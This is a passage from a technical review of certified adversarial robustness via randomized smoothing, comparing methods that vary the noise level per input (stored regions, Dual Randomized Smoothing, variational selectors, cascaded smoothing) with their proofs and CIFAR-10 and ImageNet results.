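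Using searched noise levels in training as well brought further gains, mostly on ImageNet. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose to 58.4% with Cohen and colleagues' method and 58.8% with Salman and colleagues' method. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that radius was 52.8%.

The paper's abstract reports gains of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet over the strongest baseline at radius 0.5. The paper's tables do not support these figures. The strongest baseline at that radius is Salman and colleagues' method on both data sets, and the gains over it are 6.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (13% in relative terms) and 4.2 points on ImageNet (8%). The gain on CIFAR-10 is 9 points only over MACER.

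The fixed-σ columns take the best of three noise levels, whereas the searched columns take the best over three starting levels and several numbers of search steps. This difference does not explain the gains, which also appear with one network and one number of steps. On CIFAR-10, 900 search steps raised the certified accuracy of the network trained with Salman and colleagues' method at σ = 0.25 from 46.7% to 52.1% at radius 0.5 and from zero to 21.2% at radius 1.0, while its plain accuracy stayed at 71%.

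A long search lowered plain accuracy more in networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method. For the one trained at σ = 0.25, 100 steps raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.5% and lowered plain accuracy from 74.5% to 73.2%. After 900 steps, certified accuracy at that radius was still 47.5%, but plain accuracy had fallen to 67.2%.

Alfarra and colleagues found no overlaps between balls of different classes, so the memory never changed a class or a radius in these results. Every reported radius is the one that the standard formula gives at the searched σ. The memory also had no effect when they certified against perturbations measured in ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), using uniform instead of Gaussian noise, because there were again no overlaps. In those tests, certified accuracy at ℓ1 radius 0.5 rose from 75% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 70% on ImageNet.

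The gains are therefore real for the fixed-noise classifier, but they do not test the memory.

### Attacking through the order of inputs

Súkeník and colleagues object that dependence on order gives attackers a new way to exploit the system. In the earlier counterexample with the disc, for example, the search gave the point (50, 0) class 0 with σ = 20 and a radius of about 77. If an attacker submits that point first, the system reserves a ball that covers the whole disc. It must then assign class 0 to the origin, which would otherwise get class 1, and it never returns class 1 for the rest of the session. If the origin arrives first, it keeps class 1 with radius 0.85, and the radius at (50, 0) shrinks to 49.15.

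This attack leaves every certificate valid, but the memory enforces a consistent answer that is wrong. An attacker could also submit points of another class just far enough from a target image that the image later keeps its class but gets a very small certified radius.

To force a wrong class onto x, an attacker needs an input z whose certified ball contains x but whose class differs from the one x would otherwise receive. If x and z had the same σ, the standard theorem would guarantee them the same class, so this could happen only through a sampling error. The attack therefore needs the same sudden changes in σ that make per-input certificates unsound without a memory. Súkeník and colleagues describe the attack as a possibility but do not carry it out on an image classifier.

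Critics of the method used by Alfarra and colleagues say that a fair comparison should use the worst certified accuracy over all orders of the test set. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on order in general, but reply that order makes no difference when no certified balls of different classes overlap. This holds in their experiments, where the worst order would give the published figures. A harder test would let an attacker insert their own inputs before each test image.

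Filling the memory with trusted images in advance and then freezing it would remove this weakness. The result would be a fixed function that anyone could copy to any device. But it would guarantee predictions only within the balls around the trusted images, and a new image would get no certificate.

### Storage, speed and separate devices

The memory grows with every input. For CIFAR-10 this is minor, since 10,000 images take about 31 MB. A camera that records 30 frames per second at 256 × 256 pixels produces about 21 GB an hour. The system cannot use lossy compression, because that would move the centres of the balls. Súkeník and colleagues name autonomous driving as a case where storing every input would be a serious burden.

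The system must also compare each new input with all the stored ones and, unless the input falls inside a stored ball, run a full certification. An ordinary smoothed classifier can predict from a small number of noisy copies, and its operator can compute certificates separately or not at all. A system with a memory must compute the radius immediately, because it cannot reserve the ball without it. Alfarra and colleagues measured 1.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 136 seconds per ImageNet image. These times are modestly longer than the 1.6 and 109.5 seconds that certification takes with a fixed σ, but far longer than ordinary prediction takes.

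Sun and colleagues add that stored regions prevent the system from processing inputs in parallel. This affects Wang and colleagues' method more, because the system has to determine the region before it can choose σ and run the vote. If the memory also stores classes, the votes can run in parallel and only the comparisons with the memory have to happen one at a time.

Súkeník and colleagues point out that if mobile phones run the same classifier without sharing one memory, an image inside a ball that one phone has certified can get a different class on another phone. Their example for Wang and colleagues' method is a camera that recognizes faces at the entrance to a secure building. Restarting the camera would erase the stored regions and let an attacker exploit certificates from the previous session.

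A service that runs on one central server could avoid both problems by keeping its memory in a permanent database. But its mistakes would also be permanent, because a misclassified image gives its whole ball the wrong class. If the operator later installs a better network, they must either let the old balls override the new network's predictions or delete those balls and lose their guarantees.

### Whether the radius formula still matters

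For Súkeník and colleagues, the biggest problem is probably that the memory would make any radius valid. The lookup enforces whatever radius the system stores, so the guarantee does not depend on σΦ⁻¹(p_A). They propose a deliberately absurd competitor that classifies with a very small constant σ and gives every image the same radius, just small enough that the balls around test images do not overlap. They estimate that a radius of 4 or 5 would be safe for this competitor on the CIFAR-10 test set.

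Their own experiments suggest that this estimate is too high. In their nearest-neighbour noise function, an average σ(x) about 5% above the base level means that a CIFAR-10 image is typically about 10 away from its 20 nearest training images. The test set is a fifth as large as the training set, so a typical test image should have a few other test images at about that distance. Balls of radius 5 overlap when their centres are less than 10 apart, so many would overlap. In the densest parts of the data, the average neighbour distance is only about 5, so even balls of radius 4 would overlap there. Nearest-neighbour classifiers have low accuracy on CIFAR-10, which shows that many of these neighbours belong to other classes.

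A smaller constant radius avoids this difficulty, but the objection still applies. Balls of radius 2 overlap only when two images are less than 4 apart, which should be rare in the test set. The networks that Súkeník and colleagues tested at a constant σ of 0.12 labelled 85.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a memory and a constant radius of 2, they would have a "certified accuracy" of about 85%. The best figure that Alfarra and colleagues report at that radius is 4.3%.

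Alfarra and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, writing that a memory could work with arbitrary radii but would give poor results. With large radii, many later inputs would fall into existing balls and either take the wrong class or lose most of their radius, while small radii would certify little. This is true when inputs arrive close together. On a standard test set they are far apart, so large radii do almost no harm, and the evaluation can't be used to distinguish a careful method from the absurd one.

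The formula still has one function. If R comes from the standard theorem at noise level σ(x), a vote at that level would give every point in the ball the same class as x. So when the memory overrides a later input, it imposes the class that the network's vote would give that input at noise level σ(x). A constant radius of 2 doesn't guarantee this. Even with the guarantee, the class can still be wrong. In the disc example, the vote at σ = 20 gives class 0 everywhere, including at the centre of class 1.

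The formula is still necessary with Wang and colleagues' regions, because the memory fixes only σ and each later input gets its class from its own vote. If the system certified a constant radius of 2 for every input, some of those votes could contradict the certificate and make it false. Storing σ therefore preserves the mathematics of smoothing, which storing the class would replace with a rule.

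### Why no balls clashed

Alfarra and colleagues offer three explanations for why there are no clashes. Images have so many dimensions that they lie very far apart compared with the certified radii. The few that are close enough for their balls to overlap get the same class, because training makes the predictions change slowly. And σ stays at or below about 1.0 to preserve accuracy, which limits the radii to about 4σ.

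The distances support the first and third explanations. On CIFAR-10 the largest radii in the tables are around 2.5, so two balls can overlap only if their images are less than about 5 apart, but a typical image is about 10 away from its neighbours. The test was even easier to pass on ImageNet. All the certified ℓ2 accuracies there are multiples of 0.2%, which fits a test set of 500 images. If so, the memory held at most 500 balls for a data set with a thousand classes.

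The second explanation is weaker, because it rests on pairs of unaltered images and not on inputs that an attacker chooses.

Súkeník and colleagues argue that clashes would appear in larger test sets, because the average distance to the nearest neighbour falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. That rate is correct only for data that vary in two dimensions. If the data vary in m dimensions, the number of samples within a small distance t of an image is roughly proportional to n·tᵐ. The nearest neighbour lies at roughly the distance where this number reaches one, so its distance falls as n^(−1/m).

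The difference is large. Suppose a test set grows from 10,000 to a million images:

| Dimensions in which the data vary | Fall in nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 3,072 | 0.15% |

Images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, but certainly in more than two. If they varied in 20, reducing a typical distance from 10 to 2 would take about 95 trillion times as many images. Collecting more test images of the usual kind would therefore produce clashes much more slowly than Súkeník and colleagues suggest.

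They also deny that high dimensions make clashes less likely, again assuming that σ and the radii grow in proportion to the distances between images. In Alfarra and colleagues' experiments, the fixed noise levels were only about twice as high on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, although distances should be about eight times as large at 256 × 256 pixels. The defenders' explanation therefore fits the published evaluations better.

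But neither argument about test sets applies well to a system in use, because its inputs are not independent samples. Consecutive video frames can be almost identical, even just before and after a real change of class. An attacker can submit thousands of slightly different versions of one image. In both cases inputs fall inside existing balls all the time, so the memory would have to affect the results, which it never did in the experiments.

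### A memory in a defence against backdoors

*Cert-SSB* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that a hidden pattern, called a trigger, later causes a chosen error. Earlier certified defences add noise to both the training set and the test input. Cert-SSB optimizes the noise for each sample by gradient ascent, trains several networks on the noisy data, and combines their predictions. Because the noise levels differ, it also stores a certified region for each sample and adjusts each new region so that it does not overlap with those of other samples.

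A certified backdoor defence, as Qiao and colleagues describe it, must also guarantee that the prediction stays the same whether the training data were clean or contained a sufficiently small trigger. A memory of test inputs records only the answers of networks trained on the data at hand. Keeping its regions apart makes those answers consistent with each other, but this alone doesn't show what networks trained on clean data would have answered.

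## Certifying the choice of noise level as well as the class

The stored regions of Wang, Zhai and colleagues keep certificates valid by giving every point in a region the same σ. A system can do without the memory if it chooses σ by a fixed rule and proves, for each input, that the rule returns the same σ at every point nearby. Sun and colleagues do this in Dual Randomized Smoothing. They treat the choice of σ as a classification problem with a short list of answers, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and they smooth the model that makes the choice. The standard theorem then certifies the noise level in the same way as it certifies a class. (Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use the same name for a different method, which addresses the way the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the number of dimensions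 grows.)

### Two votes for each input

The noise selector is a neural network that takes a noisy image and returns one noise level from the list. Its own noise level, σ_e, is the same for every input. Certifying an input x takes four steps.

1. Add noise of level σ_e to many copies of x, run the selector on each, and take the majority answer as σ.
2. Compute a lower bound q on the majority's share and set R_σ = σ_eΦ⁻¹(q). The selector's majority answer is the same everywhere within this distance of x.
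3. Add noise of level σ to new copies of x and certify the class by the standard procedure, which gives R_c = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
4. Report the class with the smaller of R_σ and R_c, or abstain if either vote has no clear majority.

Each certification uses half of the permitted error. To classify an input without certifying it, the system takes the same two votes on fewer copies.

Suppose σ_e = 1.0, the selector picks σ = 0.5, and p_A is 0.99 at that level. R_c is then 1.16, as before. If 95% of the selector's votes go to σ = 0.5, R_σ is 1.64 and the final radius is 1.16, so certifying the choice of σ does not reduce the radius. If only 60% do, R_σ and the final radius are both 0.25, even though p_A is still 0.99.

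The vote share the selector needs depends on the level it picks. With σ_e = 1.0 and p_A = 0.99, R_σ is at least as large as R_c if the selector's share is at least 72% for σ = 0.25, 88% for σ = 0.5 and 99% for σ = 1.0. The images that could have the largest radii therefore need the clearest selector votes. Sun and colleagues set σ_e to at least the largest level on the list, because a smaller σ_e would make the maximum possible R_σ lower than the maximum possible R_c. The drawback is that the selector has to choose a level for every image from heavily noised copies. With σ_e = 1.0, even an image that needs σ = 0.25 is classified from copies with four times as much noise.

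### Why the smaller radius is valid

Let h(z, s) again be the smoothed class at z under noise of level s. Theorem 4.1 assumes that σ(z) is constant within R_σ of x₀. For any z closer to x₀ than both R_σ and R_c,

h(z, σ(z)) = h(z, σ(x₀)) = h(x₀, σ(x₀)).

The first equality holds because z receives the same noise level as x₀. The second follows from the standard theorem for the fixed-noise classifier. Per-input searches do not establish the first equality, which extends the certificate from the fixed-noise classifier to the deployed one.

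Theorem 4.2 accounts for sampling error. If R_c is too large with probability at most α, and R_σ is too large with probability at most β, then at least one of them is too large with probability at most α + β, even if the two errors are not independent.

Sun and colleagues have formalized all their theorems and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This verifies the mathematics, but not that a particular program computes σ and the two radii as the theorems require.

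The method also avoids the statistical problem that arises from choosing σ on the samples used to bound p_A. The proof uses the selector's true majority noise level at x₀, which does not depend on any samples, and the class certificate at that level fails with probability at most α. If sampling makes the system use a different level, that is a selector error, which β already covers. The proof therefore holds even if the two certifications share noise samples.

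Splitting the permitted error reduces the radius only slightly. Sun and colleagues calculate that with σ = 1.0, 100,000 copies, and equal α and β, the radius falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877 if 99% of the copies get the winning class, and from 0.2409 to 0.2401 if 60% do.

### Does a Lipschitz proof avoid the dimensional limit?

Dual Randomized Smoothing lets σ vary by a factor of four across CIFAR-10, whereas Súkeník and colleagues found that σ can vary by only a few per cent within one certified ball. The larger variation is possible because σ stays constant within each ball, although Sun and colleagues credit their Lipschitz proof.

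The proof confirms this. It divides the input space into regions, one for each noise level on the list. It applies the Lipschitz bound only to pairs of points in the same region and gives no bound for other pairs.

The method avoids the limit in a practical sense, since the number of dimensions appears in neither R_σ nor R_c. But its certificates are short near the borders between regions, as they are with stored regions. A trained selector has the same borders on every device and in every session, whereas the borders of stored regions depend on which inputs arrived first.

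Some of the loss near borders is avoidable. As in the earlier example with two noise levels, a system could certify the class at every level on the list and, if all the levels agree, use the smallest radius. Suppose the radii at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 are 0.5, 1.16 and 0.8, all for the same class, and the selector's share is 60%. The dual method reports a radius of 0.25, but certifying the class at all three levels would give 0.5. A system that reports the larger of the two results has to divide the permitted error among all the certificates.

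### Training the selector

Sun and colleagues start with an existing classifier and measure its certified radius on each training image at every noise level on the list. They label each image with the level that gives the largest radius and discard images that get no certificate at any level. These measurements need only 100 noisy copies of each image per level, because a rough radius is enough to tell which level is best. Using 1,000 or 10,000 copies hardly changed the results.

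Choosing the wrong noise level matters more for some images than for others. Suppose one image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels, and another has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A wrong choice loses the whole certificate for the first image but reduces the radius by only 0.1 for the second. Training therefore uses soft labels, which give each level a target probability proportional to exp(radius). The targets are 14%, 71% and 14% for the first image and 32%, 36% and 32% for the second.

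The selector also has to choose the same noise level on most noisy copies of an image, or R_σ will be small. A consistency loss encourages this by comparing the selector's output probabilities on two noisy copies with their average. It penalizes both differences from the average and an average spread over several levels. The loss is weighted more heavily for images that could have a large radius, since those need a large R_σ. A separate weight compensates for some levels being the best choice much more often than others.

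Sun and colleagues found that soft labels and the consistency loss each reduced the share of images that got their best σ. But soft labels made serious mistakes rarer, and the consistency loss greatly reduced the share of images whose final radius was limited by R_σ. With both additions, certified accuracy fell slightly at small radii and rose at large ones.

Once the selector is ready, they fine-tune the classifier on images, adding noise to each at the level the selector picks. One can then retrain the selector for the new classifier and repeat. On CIFAR-10 they trained the selector twice and the classifier once, and found that further rounds would help only marginally.

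The selector can be small. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer selector did about as well as a 110-layer one, and training on a fifth of the images worked nearly as well as training on all of them.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table below extends the earlier fixed-noise results to more radii and adds the dual method and Multiscale, a method by Jeong and Shin that tries several fixed noise levels in turn. All the methods use a diffusion model and 10,000 noisy copies per certification. The figures are certified accuracies in per cent, and "fine-tuned" means the classifier or the denoiser received extra training for that method.

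| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 28.58 | 19.54 | 11.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 19.34 | 14.49 | 10.30 | 7.32 | 4.89 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.51 | 39.15 | 21.33 | 15.95 | 11.40 | 7.91 | 5.31 |
| Dual | 68.34 | 41.28 | 19.85 | 12.73 | 7.62 | 4.73 | 3.54 |
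| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.53 | 45.27 | 24.68 | 17.84 | 12.46 | 8.83 | 6.65 |

The paper's main result is its comparison with Multiscale. After fine-tuning, the dual method certifies 15.6% more images at radius 0.5 (6.1 percentage points), 20.0% more at 0.75 (5.7 points) and 15.7% more at 1.0 (3.4 points). The dual method leads at every nonzero radius in the paper's table, but its plain accuracy is 6 points lower.

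Fixed σ = 0.5 is a harder baseline. It beats the fine-tuned dual method by between 1.7 and 4.8 points at every radius up to 1.25, even though its classifier has not been fine-tuned. The dual method is 1.2 points ahead at radius 1.5, and beyond that it still certifies some images while fixed σ = 0.5 certifies none. Part of this last advantage comes from the number of samples, which limits fixed σ = 0.5 to certifying radii up to 1.6, however good its classifier is. Using 100,000 samples would raise that limit to 1.9, making it possible to certify images at radius 1.75.

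Sun and colleagues also report earlier results, for which they computed the training labels from 10,000 copies. The fine-tuned method reached 46.55% at radius 0.5 and 25.75% at 1.0, about a point higher but still below the figures for fixed σ = 0.5.

Without fine-tuning, the dual method is not the best at any radius. Fixed σ = 0.25 or 0.5 beats it at small and middle radii, and fixed σ = 1.0 beats it from 1.25 upwards. An ideal selector would give each image the σ at which the correct class has its largest radius, and its own certified radius would be large enough never to limit that one. It would at least match the best fixed σ at every radius, with at least 86.61% at radius 0 and 28.58% at radius 1.0. The dual method falls short of these figures by 18 and 9 points, and the gaps are therefore due to wrong choices of σ, short selector radii and abstentions. A selector whose inputs carry noise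 of level 1.0 captures only part of the benefit of varying σ.

Fine-tuning then adds 4.0 points at radius 0.5 and 4.8 at radius 1.0. The published comparison does not include a classifier with fixed σ = 0.5 given the same extra training, so some of the dual method's lead at large radii may come from fine-tuning rather than from choosing σ.

The dual method does offer one classifier that covers a wide range of radii. Someone who needs both a plain accuracy of 70% and some certificates at radius 2.0 has a reason to use it, because no fixed noise level in the table provides both. For guarantees up to a radius of about 1.25, a fixed σ of 0.5 is simpler and more accurate, and it takes less computation.

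### Choosing the list of levels

The list has a large effect on the results. Sun and colleagues compared six lists on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning the classifier, setting σ_e to the largest level each time. Three of them show the pattern:

| List | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5 | 78.37 | 48.42 | 25.90 | 11.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.25, 1.0 | 68.80 | 40.64 | 17.22 | 9.52 | 4.70 |
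| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 66.44 | 35.03 | 15.73 | 6.99 | 3.01 |

Adding a fourth noise level, 0.75, to the original three lowered certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues suggest that the best of four levels is harder to identify and certify. Each extra level also adds borders between levels, and the selector's vote splits between the new level and its neighbours.

The shortest list of small noise levels, 0.25 and 0.5, did best at the radii where most images have their certificates. Its selector works with half as much noise as the three-level version's. Without any fine-tuning, this two-level version beats the fine-tuned three-level version at every radius up to 1.25 and Multiscale at every radius from 0 to 1.5. Compared with fixed σ = 0.5, it gains 4.9 points of plain accuracy but loses 1.0 point of certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 2.7 at radius 1.0. For many uses, this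 is a better trade-off than the three-level version offers.

At radius 1.5, the list of 0.25 and 0.5 certifies 11.60% of images, which looks too high next to the 11.22% for fixed σ = 0.5. The list can certify this radius only when the selector picks 0.5, and the same classifier must then pass the fixed-noise test with half the permitted error, so the list should certify fewer images. The two experiments probably differed in some unreported detail, so gaps of less than half a percentage point between these tables are too small to interpret.

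### ImageNet and the cost of the method

On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used only 0.5 and 1.0 as levels:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
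| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Fixed σ = 0.5 again beats the fine-tuned dual method at every radius it can certify, though by only 0.4 points at radius 0. The dual method beats Multiscale by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% in relative terms at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. At radius 2.0 it certifies 17.0% of images, well behind Multiscale and fixed σ = 1.0. An image gets a radius of 2.0 only if at least 97.7% of the selector's votes are for σ = 1.0, and many images that σ = 1.0 can certify evidently do not meet this condition.

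Sun and colleagues had also compared their method with the figures in Jeong and Shin's paper, which gave it an advantage of roughly 1.5 times at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. Those figures came from a different classifier. The newer Multiscale figures in the table are much higher, so it is better to quote the smaller advantage over those.

The dual method takes 22.6 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image on one consumer graphics card, compared with 14.1 seconds for a fixed σ and an average of 20.2 seconds for Multiscale. Its time is the same for every image, whereas Multiscale takes up to 42.2 seconds for images that go through all three of its levels.

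Training takes little compute on CIFAR-10, about 19.5 hours on one card. On ImageNet, measuring the radii for the labels took 42 hours on 128 cards, and training the selector took another 63 hours on eight, for a total of about 5,900 card-hours. Most of that time went to the labels, so using a fifth of the training images, as in the CIFAR-10 test, could greatly reduce the total.

### A selector with a continuous output

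Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, had earlier trained a selector that can output any noise level, not just one from a list. Training it only for accuracy would push σ towards zero. They therefore add a penalty for moving away from a target level σ_t:

loss = (1 − λ) · classification loss + λ · N · (½(σ/σ_t)² − ½ − log(σ/σ_t)).

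N is again the number of dimensions, which is large for images, so the penalty on them is strong. On CIFAR-10, a σ only 10% below the target σ_t makes the factor multiplied by λ about 32, while a ten-class model that guesses at random has a classification loss of 2.3. Even λ = 0.1 therefore keeps σ close to σ_t. Hase and colleagues draw a new λ for each training batch and give it to the selector as an input, so a user can adjust the noise without retraining.

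An attacker can target the selector as well as the classifier. One defense is to run the selector on many noisy copies of the input and use the median output. By an existing theorem on median smoothing, if the input moves by less than D, the median stays between the Φ(−D/σ_m) and Φ(D/σ_m) percentiles of the selector's outputs on noisy copies of the original input, where σ_m is the noise level used for the selector. With σ_m = 0.5 and D = 0.2, these are the 34th and 66th percentiles.

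The attacked input can therefore receive any σ between two known limits. Certification requires showing that the classifier returns the same class at every level in this range, and the final radius is the smallest of the radii at those levels, or D if D is smaller. This method is sound, but the range contains infinitely many levels. Hase and colleagues check three of them, the two limits and the median, and describe the result as approximate. The base classifier could return another class at a level in between. Checking every level that the selector returned for the original input would not rule this out either, since an attacked input can produce a new value.

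Rounding the selector's output to a short list would solve this problem. Only the listed levels inside the interval would remain possible, and the system could certify the class at each of them. If the whole interval rounded to one level, the problem would reduce to the case in Theorem 4.1.

Hase and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 using a small network with four convolutional layers. Certified accuracy was better than with a fixed σ when they assumed that the attacker does not attack the selector, but under that assumption the certificate holds only for the fixed-noise classifier. When they allowed attacks on the selector, certified accuracy was close to the baseline at small radii and fell below it as the radius grew. Restricting the selector's output to a narrow range, such as 0.68 to 1.10, reduced this gap. The method's design also limited the radii it could certify. For the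 classifier trained with noise of level 1.0, the largest D was 0.4, while a fixed σ of 1.0 can certify up to about 2.5 with their 1,000 samples.

They also ran attacks with perturbations of size 0.1 and 0.3. When the attack could use the selector's gradients, an unprotected selector lost much of its accuracy. The median reduced this loss, especially at the larger size, but slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. The protected version remained more accurate than fixed noise even when the attack ran for 500 steps. These results support protecting the selector, but they cover only one kind of attack on one small network, and they do not show that the approximate radii are guaranteed.

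### Routing between several classifiers

Theorem 4.1 also holds if each noise level has its own classifier. The selector's output does not change within R_σ, so every point there goes to the same classifier. The selector then routes each image to an expert, a model trained for one noise level. An operator can reuse existing models, and adding a better one later requires retraining only the selector.

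Sun and colleagues tried this with two experts, one for σ = 0.25 and one for σ = 1.0. Replacing both with stronger models improved the combined system. Routing cannot give an image a larger radius than its expert would, so the system depends on good experts. Sun and colleagues add that the experts need not use smoothing. A smoothed router could choose between networks with any kind of certificate, and the final radius would again be the smaller of the router's radius and the chosen network's. In 2021, Mueller and colleagues had built a related system whose router, certified by a deterministic method, chose between one standard and one robust network.

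The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) emphasizes, so some routers don't need their own certificate. If the base classifier f uses each noisy copy to pick an expert for that copy, the router is part of f, and the ordinary certificate covers it. The dual method's router does need its own certificate, because it chooses the noise level and the expert once, before the second vote, for all the copies in that vote.

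This distinction matters for *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which certifies mixture-of-experts language models. In each layer of these models, a router sends every token, or piece of text, to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. *CertMoE* smooths by hiding random words instead of adding Gaussian noise, and the radius is the number of words an attacker may change. The router and all the experts together form one fixed function from text to label, so routing alone cannot invalidate a smoothing certificate. The paper argues, however, that existing certificates fail because a changed text can activate different experts, which makes the model a different function.

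In the experiments on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, attacks changed the prediction inside the certified region for 33% to 39% of the certificates from two existing methods, although the permitted error was 10%. A more likely cause of these failures is a constant in the certificate that depends on how the model treats the attacked text. A certifier does not know that text, so a safe bound has to set the constant to its maximum of 1. Wang, Gao and colleagues instead estimate it from samples, as an earlier masking method did. They also estimate each smoothed prediction from only 100 masked copies, so close votes can change by chance.

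Their own method resembles the dual one. It first certifies that the most-used experts stay within a larger pool when the text changes. It then certifies the class for a version of the model restricted to that pool, reports the smaller radius and adds up the error probabilities. The link between the two certificates is weak because the first covers the most-used experts averaged over tokens and masked copies, so a single token can still go to an expert outside the pool. The restricted model and the real one may then give different answers.

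On SST-2, the violation rate fell to between 0% and 12%, but the share of texts with a certificate also fell, in one case from 86% to 22%. Withholding certificates from borderline texts would lower the violation rate under almost any method. In one test on news topics, where the share with a certificate hardly changed, the violation rate fell only from 17.9% to 17.3%, still well above the permitted 10%.

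## Using several noise levels in one fixed procedure

Three other repairs apply the same predetermined procedure, with several noisy steps, to every input and certify the output of the whole procedure. Unlike the dual method, they have no separate noise function to certify.

### Trying the largest noise level first

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) proposed cascaded smoothing, listed as Multiscale in the previous section's tables. With noise levels 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25, it works as follows.

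1. Take a vote at σ = 1.0. If a class gets more than half of the votes, return it and stop.
2. Otherwise, take a new vote at σ = 0.5 and apply the same rule.
3. Otherwise, do the same at σ = 0.25. If no class gets more than half there either, abstain.

In practice the vote shares are estimates, so the system abstains if the confidence interval for the top share includes one half. Passing the input on to a smaller noise level would be risky, because an attacker inside the certified radius could push the first vote close to one half, and the smaller noise level, which the certificate does not cover, might then return a different class.

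### Why the earlier stages need certifying too

Suppose the cascade stops at level σ_k and returns class A for the input x. It also returns A for an attacked input if two conditions hold there:

- At σ_k, class A still has more than half of the votes.
- At every larger level, no other class has more than half.

The second condition is needed because the cascade tries the larger levels first. Although they did not decide the answer at x, class B could win at one of them on the attacked input, and the cascade would then stop and return B. If A wins at a larger level, the answer is still A, so A's share there does not matter. The smaller levels don't matter either, because the cascade never reaches them.

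Both conditions follow from the Lipschitz proof for constant noise, applied to each level separately. Class A keeps its majority at σ_k up to a distance of σ_kΦ⁻¹(p_A). A rival with share q at a larger level σ_j needs a distance of at least σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − q) to reach one half. Theorem 3.1 of Jeong and Shin therefore gives the certified radius

R = min( σ_kΦ⁻¹(p_A), σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − q) ),

where the minimum covers every rival class at every larger level.

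For example, a cascade might use σ = 1.0 and then σ = 0.5. At σ = 1.0, class A gets 40% of the votes and class B gets 35%. No class reaches one half, so the cascade moves to σ = 0.5, where A gets 99%. The second vote alone would give a radius of 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. But a perturbation of size 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.65) = 0.39 could raise B's share at σ = 1.0 to one half, so the certified radius is only 0.39. The first stage would stop limiting the radius only if B's share there were below about 12%.

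A good early stage therefore spreads its votes widely when its prediction is uncertain. If each of ten classes gets 10% of the votes at σ = 1.0, no rival can win within a radius of 1.28. With only two classes, the cascade hardly works because one class almost always gets more than half the votes at the first stage.

Unlike the dual method, this theorem allows the noise level to change inside the certified ball. For example, the procedure may stop at σ = 0.5 for x and at σ = 1.0 for the attacked input, as long as it returns the same class for both. The limit on nearby noise levels does not apply because the certificate uses vote shares from several levels.

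The threshold can also be higher than one half. With a threshold p₀, the first distance becomes σ_k(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)), and the second becomes σ_j(Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Φ⁻¹(q)). The formula in the main text of the paper is only valid for p₀ = 0.5. (The general version in its appendix has a "min" that should be a "max". As printed, it never gives a positive radius.)

The rivals' shares need upper confidence bounds, so a certificate from the third stage relies on three sets of samples. Jeong and Shin suggest dividing the permitted error α by the number of stages the cascade used. This allows slightly too much error, because the number of stages used depends on the samples. With three levels, each possible stopping point could contribute an error of up to α, so a simple bound on the total is 3α. Computing one set of intervals per stage, each with error α/3, would keep the total at or below α whichever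 stage decides.

### What the cascade gains

Jeong and Shin tested the cascade on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model as denoiser and 10,000 samples per vote. They also fine-tuned the denoiser, because it sometimes turns a noisy image into a clear picture of the wrong class, and the cascade cannot correct a confident mistake at an early stage. One of their two training losses rewards correct answers on denoised images. The other applies when two noisy copies of an image get the same wrong class, and pushes their predictions apart. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent:

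| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 89.5 | 59.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 75.3 | 50.6 | 31.0 | 14.3 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5, fine-tuned | 75.1 | 53.3 | 32.5 | 15.3 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | 11.8 |
| Cascade of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 80.5 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 11.8 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 |
| Cascade of 0.25 and 0.5, fine-tuned | 85.1 | 53.3 | 32.9 | 14.9 |

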